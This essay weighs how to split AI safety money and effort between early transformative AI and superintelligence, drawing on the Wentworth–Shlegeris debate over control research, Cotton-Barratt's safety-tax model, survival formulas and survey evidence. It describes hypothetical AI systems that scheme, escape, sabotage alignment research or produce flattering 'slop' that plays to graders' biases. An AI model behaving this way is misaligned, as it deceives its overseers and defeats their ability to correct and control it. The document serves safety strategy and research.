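# How to Divide AI Safety Effort Between Early Transformative AI and Superintelligence

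## Two views of where misalignment risk peaks

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Many researchers think a sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill large numbers of people or permanently take control away from humanity. They disagree about when that danger is greatest, and anyone who funds, directs or does safety work takes a position on this, if only implicitly.

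The disagreement is about two stages of AI capability. Early transformative AI is the first AI that can automate much of research and so speed up technological change, and it is roughly as able as human experts. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers can experiment on near-human models, which are at or around expert human ability and include today's strongest models, but they cannot yet experiment on superintelligence. Risk concentration at a stage is the share of total catastrophic risk that falls at that stage.

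Both sides agree that misalignment risk rises with capability, at least for a while. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives the main reasons. Companies will give more capable systems more autonomy and wider access because that is productive, and such systems can more easily acquire power. The two sides disagree about how much of the danger is already present with early transformative AI, and about what happens to it afterwards.

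### The resources to divide

A research portfolio is the division of money, people, computing power and political effort among kinds of safety work. Money is the easiest part to count. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecasts about $250 million this year from the next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation. Public money is smaller. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, leads a £27 million alignment research programme with outside partners. Because so much of the 2026 money is new, funders can change the overall split considerably without cutting existing grants.

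People are scarcer. By one count from September 2025, about 620 people worked at technical AI safety organizations and about 490 at policy, governance and advocacy organizations. Academics objected that the count misses a good deal of university work, but the proportions are still informative. Only eight of the 620 were at groups listed under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, reasoning and self-modification in idealized agents.

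Outsiders know least about computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of released models. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate the rest. Political effort, which consists of campaigns, expert time and credibility with governments, has no budget line and can serve quite different ends. According to Manifund, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a major individual donor, include datacenter certifications, speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

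### Wentworth's case that the danger comes later

In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published an essay arguing against research on AI control. Control is a family of techniques for safely getting useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to subvert their developers. It mainly defends against scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. Redwood Research, a nonprofit led by Buck Shlegeris, developed much of the approach.

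Wentworth divides the future into a period of early transformative AI and a period of superintelligence, and he thinks early systems are unlikely to kill us themselves. In the disaster he considers most likely, a research laboratory that is trying to be careful asks its early AI to work out how to align superintelligence. The AI returns what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Aligning superintelligence is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement on it is systematically flawed, so the alignment team misses the error. The laboratory concludes that it has solved the problem, builds a superintelligence and loses control of it.

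This story does not require an AI with a hidden aim. In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth attributed the slop to reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever outputs score well. Where good work is hard to recognize, the people or programs that assign scores have predictable biases, and an output that plays to those biases can outscore a better one. In one variant, the AI has learned to flatter and mostly produces clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will succeed. In others, the fault lies mostly with the laboratory, because its leaders never ask for help with alignment, they want only the appearance of safety, or the organization cannot implement a good solution when it has one.

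Control research, as mostly practiced until then, would prevent none of this, and it would not carry over to the later period. Redwood's researchers had written that they expected control to fail for "wildly superintelligent" systems, because the method works only if the AI is not too much more capable than the humans and weaker models overseeing it. Wentworth concluded that control addresses a small slice of the total risk and deserves correspondingly little effort.

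### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris accepted much of this as a reasonable account of the limits of control, but he found the essay "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research. He thought that stopping early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good under many assumptions about what comes next, and that anyone who proposed to ignore the problem bore the burden of proof. He also described control more broadly than Wentworth had, including in it the problem of getting useful research out of scheming AI systems, on which Redwood had done only initial work. He expected control techniques to reduce risk from moderately superintelligent systems too.

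Shlegeris presented the 20% as a judgement. He had not published a detailed estimate, partly because it would require forecasting messy events, such as whether an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control. Robustness alone cannot determine a percentage, since plenty of safety work is robustly good and the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Wentworth's essay does not provide a percentage either, because it ranks slop above scheming without showing by how much. It also gives readers who doubt that ranking little reason to accept it.

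The two came closest to the root of the matter in a later exchange. Shlegeris said that Wentworth seemed committed to the view that huge numbers of scheming AIs, each as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, would not matter. Wentworth answered with several ways in which that situation might never arise or might be manageable:

- The decisive systems may come before there are large numbers of such AIs.
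- Simple measures, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, may still catch schemers.
- Scheming may not develop by default, or may fail because the AIs do not fully cooperate with one another.
- The whole picture of a society of artificial von Neumanns may be the wrong one.

Shlegeris replied that slop is probably much harder to fix if the AIs are also scheming, so the two problems cannot be divided between separate camps as neatly as the essay implies. About eight months after publication, Wentworth wrote that they had identified the crux (how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix) but had not debated it.

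Redwood has since moved some way towards Wentworth's view. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, expects that sloppy work made to look good will probably be the main safety problem around the time AI fully automates AI research. He calls his concern similar to Wentworth's, though he is more hopeful that some employees will notice and that countermeasures will help. His forecast assumes that models still reason in text that humans can read and have no large memory that humans cannot inspect. Greenblatt thinks this assumption will probably fail before full automation, and in that case he would worry much more about scheming at that point. He worries about scheming at much higher levels of capability regardless. So one of Wentworth's reassurances, that people can read the models' reasoning, depends on a design choice that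 companies may reverse.

### Cotton-Barratt's peak in between

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI strategy, had proposed a different answer three months before Wentworth's essay. He frames the problem as a safety tax, meaning how much developers must invest to stay safe as they advance a dangerous technology. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the tax vary with capability, so that one can ask where it peaks. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) then puts the peak for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence, beyond human experts but short of the strongest systems.

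He expects the tax to be low for AI that is about as good as humans at research and strategic planning. Such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, given the computing power this takes. It might instead covertly use an existing laboratory's resources and steer its work. But the laboratory controls the hardware and can scan for this, so the AI would have to keep an overwhelming advantage in information. Any failure would also be more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe.

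He argues that the tax also falls as AI approaches strong superintelligence. There must be some way to build a mind that reliably does useful and safe thinking, and researchers should get better at finding it. By then, moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the theory, and developers will have had a lot of practice.

While humans do most research, no field can race far ahead of the others. Once AI is strongly superintelligent, it can probably automate any field, so progress depends largely on where people direct computing power. Between these points, automation is uneven, and AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research but not others. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate capabilities research first, because its success is easier to measure and because good safety work may require philosophical competence that capabilities work doesn't need. Developers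 and governments will also have less shared knowledge of the dangers in this middle period than they will later, which makes it harder for them to agree to a high safety tax.

The falling half of this curve is more doubtful than the rising half. In the comments, Will Aldred gave only a 30 to 40% chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it were trying to do what its users want. Cotton-Barratt replied that he needed only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions whose empirical answers nobody can yet test. Developers could select for that in toy settings where they know the answers. This is a fair reply, but the fall also presupposes that the world gets through the middle period, which Wentworth doubts. And a high tax is dangerous only if developers fail to pay it, so whether risk peaks when the tax does depends on how well they coordinate.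 Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in the picture.

He does not conclude that work on early systems should stop. The period of early systems is the first with appreciable risk, and nobody can go back to it. He also wants more political groundwork for coordination in the later period and faster development of AI applications that could help people through it.

### Where the mistake happens and where the harm comes

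The stage where risk peaks can mean either the stage at which the catastrophe occurs or the stage at which someone makes the mistake that leads to it. In Wentworth's central scenario, a superintelligence kills people, but the fatal mistake happens earlier, when a laboratory accepts bad research from an early transformative AI. Two people who believe every detail of this scenario could therefore still place the risk at different stages.

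| Mistake | Harm | Example | Work that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early transformative AI | Early transformative AI | A scheming model escapes and attacks people | Control, security, tests for scheming |
| Early transformative AI | Superintelligence | A laboratory trusts wrong alignment research from an AI with no hidden aim | Better ways to judge AI research; theory to judge it against |
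| Early transformative AI | Superintelligence | A scheming model sabotages alignment research | Control, independent checks on results |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | The same stage or later | Developers automate capabilities research well ahead of safety research | Coordination to slow down, with preparation beforehand |

The middle rows matter most for an allocation, because a funder who looks only at where the harm occurs will tend to miss them. For example, in Redwood's plan for the later period, Greenblatt expects a handoff, when AI systems take over primary responsibility for safety research. He hopes the first AIs to take over will be trustworthy enough to align their successors, which will then align theirs. If that works, humans never have to align a superintelligence themselves. But if the first AIs are subtly unreliable, later systems inherit their errors, and the damage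 may not show until systems are far beyond human ability.

### The two standard portfolios

People who expect the most danger around early transformative AI tend to favour empirical work on near-human models. They run experiments on how misalignment arises, build control techniques, and design evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They also want rules for how companies use AI to automate AI research. They favour this work because the systems already exist or soon will, so researchers can test whether a method works.

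People who expect the most danger from superintelligence tend to favour theory and slower development. They doubt that results on near-human models will carry over to systems that can outthink their overseers, so they want principles that would hold for any such system, such as those sought in agent foundations. Theory takes time, so many of them also want development paused or banned. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth gave another argument for theory: once people understand a domain as well as they understand electrical engineering, company leaders can apply the knowledge more easily, regulators can base rules on it, and middling researchers are less likely to fool themselves. A commenter objected that no amount of understanding would fix a laboratory whose leaders never ask for safety work. Political effort looks more useful for that problem.

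Neither package follows strictly from the belief that usually goes with it. Someone persuaded by Wentworth's scenario has good reason to fund work on evaluating the research that early AI produces, which is part of the empirical portfolio, while Cotton-Barratt wants to keep the early work and add political preparation for a slowdown. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a path on which AI has little impact until a breakthrough sets off a rapid rise to superintelligence. Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research is especially important for that path, and that preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying.

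## Calculating how to divide effort between the two stages

Neither Shlegeris nor Wentworth calculated how to divide effort. A small model can turn beliefs about risk into a split and show which beliefs affect it most. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so any numbers used are illustrative.

### Survival as a product

Humanity has to get through both stages. Let s₁ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI during the period of early transformative AI. Let s₂ be the chance of avoiding one from superintelligence, given that the early period went well. The chance of surviving both is

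S = s₁ × s₂

and the risk at each stage is r = 1 − s. A risk counts towards the stage where the harm comes, so the bad alignment research in Wentworth's central scenario adds to r₂.

A commenter on Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) put made-up numbers into this model. Wentworth had called 2 to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, and he thinks superintelligence is extremely dangerous by default. The commenter set the early risk at 10% and the later risk at 99%, and supposed that a billion dollars would either halve the early risk or cut the later one by one percentage point.

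| Spending | s₁ | s₂ | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

Alignment research raises the chance of survival 18 times as much as control research here, but the commenter concluded that both deserve billions. Even control research's gain of 0.05 percentage points amounts to four million expected lives in a world of eight billion people, at $250 each. The commenter thought this held under many assumptions as long as doom is not certain, and so denied that the model makes a case against control research. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that control research is worth its cost, but the same numbers heavily favour alignment research for a funder who cannot afford both.

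### What a unit of effort is worth

The commenter assumed that halving a 10% risk costs the same as cutting a 99% risk to 98%. The assumption is easier to understand when the chance of survival, s, is converted into odds, s/(1 − s). Halving the early risk moves the odds of survival from 9:1 to 19:1, and cutting the later risk by one point moves them from 1:99 to 1:49. Both steps roughly double the odds. Each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, and the commenter assumed that a billion dollars buys one such increase in either field.

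A general rule follows. Let L = ln(s/(1 − s)). A small increase dL raises s by s(1 − s)dL. Dividing by s gives the proportional increase, (1 − s)dL, which is r·dL. Because S is a product, raising either factor by 1% raises S by 1%. So

proportional gain in S = r × the amount added to the log-odds

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises overall survival by about 1% at a stage with 10% risk, 5% at 50% risk and 9.9% at 99% risk. The risk changes along the way for larger steps and the gains compound, which is why the commenter's ratio is 18 rather than 9.9.

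Because r cannot exceed 1, even extreme pessimism about superintelligence has a limited effect on the answer. Raising the risk estimate from 50% to 99% only about doubles the weight on that stage. Disagreement about the early stage can change the answer more, because the top of Wentworth's range for successful scheming is ten times the bottom.

Log-odds measure the effect of effort, but they are a poor goal in themselves. For example, a gamble that is equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall. That is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance, but the gamble has lower average log-odds.

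The rule would be different if the catastrophe had to get past several defences in turn. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) model human extinction this way, with layers of prevention, response and resilience. The layers' chances of failure multiply, so halving any one of them halves the total risk. Across the two stages of AI, the chances of survival multiply instead, because failure at either stage is enough for catastrophe. Within a stage, the layered model often fits better, for instance when a scheming model has to get past both monitoring and security. Cotton-Barratt et al. also warn that halving a probability close to 100% may be much harder than halving a small one, a difficulty that log-odds also build in.

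### From the rule to a split

If each billion dollars always added the same amount to the log-odds, the whole budget should go to the riskier stage until the two risks were equal. With the commenter's numbers, that would mean doubling the odds almost ten times, at a cost of about $10 billion, before funding any control research. Splitting the budget before that point makes sense only if returns diminish.

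Suppose instead that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Then L = constant + k ln x, where x is the effort on a stage and k is the strength of these logarithmic returns. One more unit of effort adds k/x to the log-odds, and so raises survival by the proportion rk/x. At the best split this quantity is the same for both stages, since otherwise moving effort from one to the other would help. Therefore

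x₁ : x₂ = r₁k₁ : r₂k₂

The formula uses the risks that result from the chosen split. Suppose an even split would leave the risk at 10% for early systems and 99% for superintelligence, and k is 1 at both stages. Putting those risks straight into the formula gives early systems 9% of the effort. But this cut raises their risk to 38%, so the 10% figure no longer applies. The split and the risks are consistent when early systems get about 19% of the effort and their risk is 23%. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.90% with the even split, 1.12% when early systems get 9% of the effort, and 1.25% when they get 19%.

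The formula can also be used in reverse to find the beliefs that would justify a given percentage. If Shlegeris's 20% is the share for the early stage and returns are equal, the early risk must be a quarter of the later one, for example 10% and 40%. If the risk from superintelligence is 99%, the early risk would have to be about 25%, which is above Wentworth's range. These estimates are rough because control is not quite the same as work on early systems.

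### When early AI can help with superintelligence

Up to this point, a belief that the danger comes late counts against work on early systems. That can change if early AI does research on aligning its successors. Let q be the chance that early AI yields sound safety research which developers then use. If it does, humanity survives the superintelligence stage with probability a. If it does not, the probability is b. Then

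s₂ = q·a + (1 − q)·b

If s₁ = 0.9, a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and q = 0.3, then s₂ = 0.31 and overall survival is 27.9%. Raising q to 0.4 increases survival to 34.2%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. Halving the early risk while q stays at 0.3 adds only about 1.6 points. Someone who holds these beliefs thinks most of the harm comes late, since superintelligence carries a 69% risk and early AI a 10% risk, but should still care a great deal about how people use early systems.

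Ten points of q may not cost the same as five points of early risk. A fairer comparison doubles the odds of each input in turn:

| Input | Work that might improve it | Before | After | Survival | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | Better ways to judge AI research, and to get developers to use it | 30% | 46% | 38.1% | 10.2 |
| b | Theory that does not depend on AI's help | 10% | 18% | 33.1% | 5.2 |
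| a | Wider use of sound methods among developers | 80% | 89% | 30.3% | 2.4 |
| s₁ | Control and security | 90% | 95% | 29.4% | 1.5 |

Doubling the odds of q could well take the most effort of the four, because judging alignment research is hard to supervise. It would have to take about seven times as much effort as doubling the odds of s₁ for the two to have the same benefit per unit of effort.

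The table also divides the work too neatly. Control in Shlegeris's broad sense can raise q as well as s₁. If a control programme halved the early risk and also added two points to q, it would raise the chance of survival by 2.9 points instead of 1.6. Theory can raise q as well as b, by giving people something to check the AI's research against.

Each point of q adds s₁(a − b) points of survival, so the value of raising q depends heavily on the gap between a and b. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal even after sound research by early AI might set a at 0.2. With b still at 0.1, ten more points of q would add only 0.9 points of survival. Someone very optimistic about human theory might set b at 0.6 and leave a at 0.8, in which case the same ten points would add 1.8. The case for improving early AI's research is strongest for people who think the problem is solvable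 but doubt that humans will solve it on their own.

The equation leaves out other links between the stages. Safety work can speed up AI, which shortens the lead time. The kind of escape Shlegeris worried about would also lower both a and b if it rushed developers into superintelligence. A commenter suggested that control could instead do harm by preventing the minor disasters that would have alarmed people in time. Shlegeris answered that the same argument would count against alignment research, and that control techniques might catch an AI trying to do something bad. Such evidence could alarm people without a disaster.

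### Nobody knows the strength of returns

The economist Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard", where hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe. In one of his scenarios, whether a regulator can cap the hazard without delaying any advance in AI by more than a year depends on this productivity. Without protection, the last model's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety. If the true productivity is much more than 40% lower, no policy can meet both limits.

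There is an argument that k varies less than one might fear. In an earlier essay on choosing research problems, Cotton-Barratt estimates it as

k = p / ln(y/z)

where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches y. An even chance of success by a thousand times today's effort gives a k of about 0.07. A two-in-three chance by a hundred times today's effort gives about 0.14. Because the most speculative quantity is inside a logarithm, Cotton-Barratt thinks it is hard for it to change the final answer by more than about an order of magnitude. His k measures the added chance of success rather than log-odds, so its values cannot go straight into the formula for the split, but the range is a useful guide.

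Unfortunately, with only two stages, an order-of-magnitude difference in returns changes the division of effort a lot. If the risks at the chosen split are 10% for early systems and 90% for superintelligence, early systems get 10% of the effort when returns are equal, 53% when returns to early work are ten times stronger, and about 1% when they are ten times weaker.

Cotton-Barratt also says k can collapse if a problem is impossible or clearly not solvable soon. Aligning superintelligence without AI's help may be such a problem. One commenter on Wentworth's essay wrote that most people in AI safety do not think unassisted humans are remotely on track to do it within ten years.

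The logarithmic shape is an assumption. Cotton-Barratt derives it for fields with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is largely unrelated to their benefit. In such fields, each doubling of effort solves a similar number of problems. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems all worked on in parallel, doubling the effort cut the value of an additional unit of effort by a factor of 1.4, compared with the 2 predicted by the logarithmic law. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He expects the law to fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth much more than the rest. Agent foundations may meet both conditions, because it is a tiny field and might depend on a single theoretical breakthrough.

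More computing power for AI reasoning will not necessarily bring better returns. The post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a researcher who generates many proposals and always picks the best. For many distributions of quality, the gains grow at most logarithmically with the number of proposals, and for a normal distribution they grow even more slowly. A process that occasionally produces outstanding proposals can do better, but only if the researcher can recognize them, which is the hard part in alignment research.

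Economists sometimes use a different curve. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that spending shrinks risk exponentially towards a floor that no amount of money can lower. Jones does not know how effective the spending is either, so in his simulations spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from 0 to 99% of the removable risk. If his curve holds at both stages, the value of a little more effort at each stage is proportional to the removable risk divided by the chance of survival. If the risk is again 10% at the early stage and 90% at the later one, and all of it is removable at the same rate, an extra unit of effort is worth 81 times as much at the later stage, compared with nine times under the log-odds rule. Early work would be worth more only if research could remove less than about 1% of the risk from superintelligence. Two people with the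 same risk estimates can therefore reach very different splits if they assume different curves.

### The stages are correlated

Multiplying s₁ by s₂ gives the right answer only if s₂ is estimated for a world in which the early stage has already gone well. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI risk researcher Yudkowsky, argues that people often forget to condition on the earlier successes, or revise their beliefs too little when they imagine them. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

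Correlation also changes the value of work on the early stage. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and each is equally likely:

| World | s₁ | s₂ | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 98% | 80% | 78.4% |
| Alignment is hard | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Survival is 40.7% on average, but averaging each column before multiplying gives 33.6%, which is too pessimistic. Averaging first also overstates the benefit of early work. Halving the early risk in both worlds seems to add 4.5 percentage points but actually adds 0.9. Nearly all the early catastrophes happen in the hard world, where superintelligence causes a catastrophe 95% of the time even if the early one is prevented. The benefit of early work therefore depends on the chance of surviving superintelligence in the worlds it saves, which can be far below s₂. This supports Wentworth, at least against control research that only prevents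 early catastrophes. A funder who is unsure which overall view of the future is right faces a similar problem.

### More than two stages

The formula extends to any number of stages, with effort at each in proportion to r × k, but the answer then depends on how finely one divides the future. With risks of 10% and 50% and equal returns, early systems get 17% of the effort. Cotton-Barratt's account of the safety tax would suggest dividing superintelligence into a moderate and a strong stage. If these are equally dangerous and still carry a 50% risk together, each carries about 29%, and the share for early systems falls slightly, to 15%. If each new stage is instead given a risk of 50%, the early share falls to 9% and the estimated chance of surviving every stage halves, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky warns that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long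 enough list of stages can make any outcome look unlikely.

More stages also mean more points at which one generation of AI must help with the next. Wentworth says that each generation has to get its successor to solve the remaining problems, all the way up to superintelligence. If there are three steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only about 51%.

Gan models capability as rising continuously, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so there is no need to choose between stages. Early safety research can help throughout, because the knowledge it produces lowers the hazard of every later AI model. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), estimates the effect of shifting computing power from customers to safety research,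 with the largest shift early on. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this cuts the risk to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

Gan's case for spending early is weaker if safety research quickly becomes more productive as AI improves, or if knowledge about one generation of models loses its value for the next, as Wentworth expects of control research. Either would favor later research, though waiting leaves the earlier models less protected.

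## Checking a risk estimate for tractability bias

The formula for dividing effort has two inputs for each stage: the risk, r, and the strength of returns to work on it, k. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort reduces a risk, so it belongs in k. Tractability bias is the tendency to believe that the risk lies where one knows how to work on it, which makes tractability affect the estimate of r as well.

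Counting tractability twice can substantially change a budget. Suppose a funder puts the risk at 30% for each stage and thinks returns to work on early systems are three times as high as returns to work on superintelligence. The formula gives early systems 75% of the effort. If the ease of early work also leads the funder to change the risk estimates to 45% for early systems and 15% for superintelligence, early systems get 90%, and superintelligence's share falls from 25% to 10%.

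The bias also pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. In the formula, r is the risk that remains after the work people actually do. People will probably reduce a risk that is easy to work on, so knowing how to work on it is usually a reason to lower r.

### How the bias arises

The bias is also called the streetlight effect, after a story about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) applies the story to alignment research. He thinks most of the field works on easy problems, whether or not they are likely bottlenecks to human survival.

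Part of Wentworth's explanation is that people choose careers in which they can make progress. He imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check. She learns why it is hard, realizes she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He gets some toy results and stays. After many such choices, the field is mostly people like Bob, and newcomers who ask what matters hear mostly from them. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, since the same sorting would happen either way.

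Funders reinforce this because they can see Bob's results but not whether those results make survival more likely. Even a careful ranking of research can favour quick results. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research. It counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements", and it acknowledges that this disadvantages slower work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) used failures that public benchmarks can already measure. That is sensible for an experiment, but a funder who sees many such results may start to think measurable failures are most of the problem.

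AI companies have a further motive for bias. Wentworth describes a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers and adopts the view that leaves more room for racing ahead. But people do not always believe what suits their employer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for staff at Anthropic. Greenblatt works at Redwood, which specializes in control, yet he expects sloppy work to be a bigger problem than scheming around the time of full automation.

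Experiments also give visible feedback, which builds confidence. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who say expert intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular and the expert has had enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. Researchers can meet these conditions for some questions about near-human models, but the confidence they gain from experiments may carry over to the question of which stage will bring a catastrophe, for which nobody can meet them.

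Wentworth suspects that people also flinch from hard problems before thinking them through. In his example, a researcher notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors humans use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She sees nowhere to start, so she goes back to something easier and then finds a justification, for instance that her work is for near-term AI, which will solve the harder problem. But people can also reach that position by careful argument, so holding it doesn't show that someone flinched. One commenter doubted that flinching is common, because the field rewards people for pointing out new difficulties.

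### Have researchers estimated only part of the risk?

In a footnote to his essay against control research, Wentworth says he hears many researchers put the chance of doom at 2–20%. He thinks they do so because that is about how likely they consider successful scheming by early transformative AI. He expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, so he thinks they have estimated a small part of the risk and reported it as the total.

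Wentworth gives no data for this charge. The nearest evidence is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The 75 who replied found the scenarios about equally likely on average, so as a group they did not equate catastrophe with any one scenario. But individuals had strong and differing opinions, so the charge could be true of some of them.

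A broader charge is that whole research plans avoid the hard part of alignment. *The Field of AI Alignment* mostly assumes this. For the detailed case, it cites Wentworth's earlier series and a 2022 essay on how various plans miss the hard bits, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential alignment organization. Sensor tampering is one of Wentworth's examples of a hard part, because it breaks the cycle of trial and correction that engineers normally rely on.

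A commenter objected that theorists do not agree on what the hard parts are. The lists that Wentworth cites differ from one another, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote down 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. A plan may therefore miss what Soares considers the hard part because its author is biased or understands the problem differently.

### The same bias in theorists and advocates of a halt

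Theorists and advocates of a halt also gain from views that make their own work central. If the danger comes from systems unlike any that exist, theory becomes more important relative to experiments on current models. If no technical work can be ready in time, a halt is the only adequate response.

Career choice can produce these beliefs too. People who doubt that near-human models can teach us much about superintelligence tend to move into theory or advocacy, where their colleagues share the doubt. Wentworth thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. He wants to recruit physicists, who he says tend to see ways to make progress where others see none, into a mostly separate community. One reviewer read most of Wentworth's essay as a complaint from someone who prefers physics-style work to what the average alignment researcher likes.

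Money can have a similar effect. A commenter on Wentworth's essay against control described a loop in which donors who believe AI is dangerous give researchers money, the money raises the researchers' status, and their status makes their claims more convincing. Advocacy groups may be especially susceptible, because they raise money by persuading people that disaster is likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers worry a large survey leaned towards alarm. It also notes that the group behind the survey had received money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Others reply that anyone who wants money or fame has far better options than AI safety.

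Theorists also get little feedback that could correct them. If a near-human model behaves well, a theorist who expects superintelligence to be different has no reason to change their mind. They may be right, but a mistaken theorist would react the same way. One commenter guessed that alignment researchers have lost as much by persisting with irrelevant problems or doomed approaches as by choosing easy problems. The commenter pointed to how little progress many of the leading agendas of 2018 had made.

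The opposite mistake from counting tractability twice is treating difficulty as a sign of importance. An unsolved problem leaves more risk than a solved one only if humanity has to solve it to survive. A problem on which nobody makes progress may be irrelevant or badly posed.

Self-flattery can lead people to believe in a danger as easily as it can lead them to believe in their own methods. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer who had considered working in AI safety attributes that belief to self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning, misleading language and anchoring on unjustified probability estimates.

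### Survey evidence is thin

A good test would be to ask a large sample of alignment researchers to divide the risk between early transformative AI and superintelligence, then compare the answers by field of work. None of the surveys below did this.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared beliefs by type of job. He emailed 1,090 AI experts and got 111 responses. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the average ratings for two of them:

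| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The gaps are large, but the group of safety researchers was tiny, and most came from a single fellowship. All nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. He also compared safety researchers with everyone else, so we can't tell from his data whether control researchers and theorists differ.

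According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an older survey by Müller and Bostrom found that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who thought the question was silly may not have replied.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 20%. Bensinger plotted technical and strategy researchers separately but did not analyse the difference. His figures for respondents at leading organizations allow a crude comparison. Of the 15 technical researchers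 in that group, 10 gave an answer above 10%, compared with one of the four other respondents. We would expect such a gap from tractability bias, because the question was about harm that technical research could prevent. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 18% of the time.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives better evidence about which research people favour. It covers about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and least excited about theory. They also generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress there feels tangible, measurable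 and prestigious. They did not test this, and their company pursues neglected approaches that they would mostly class as theory.

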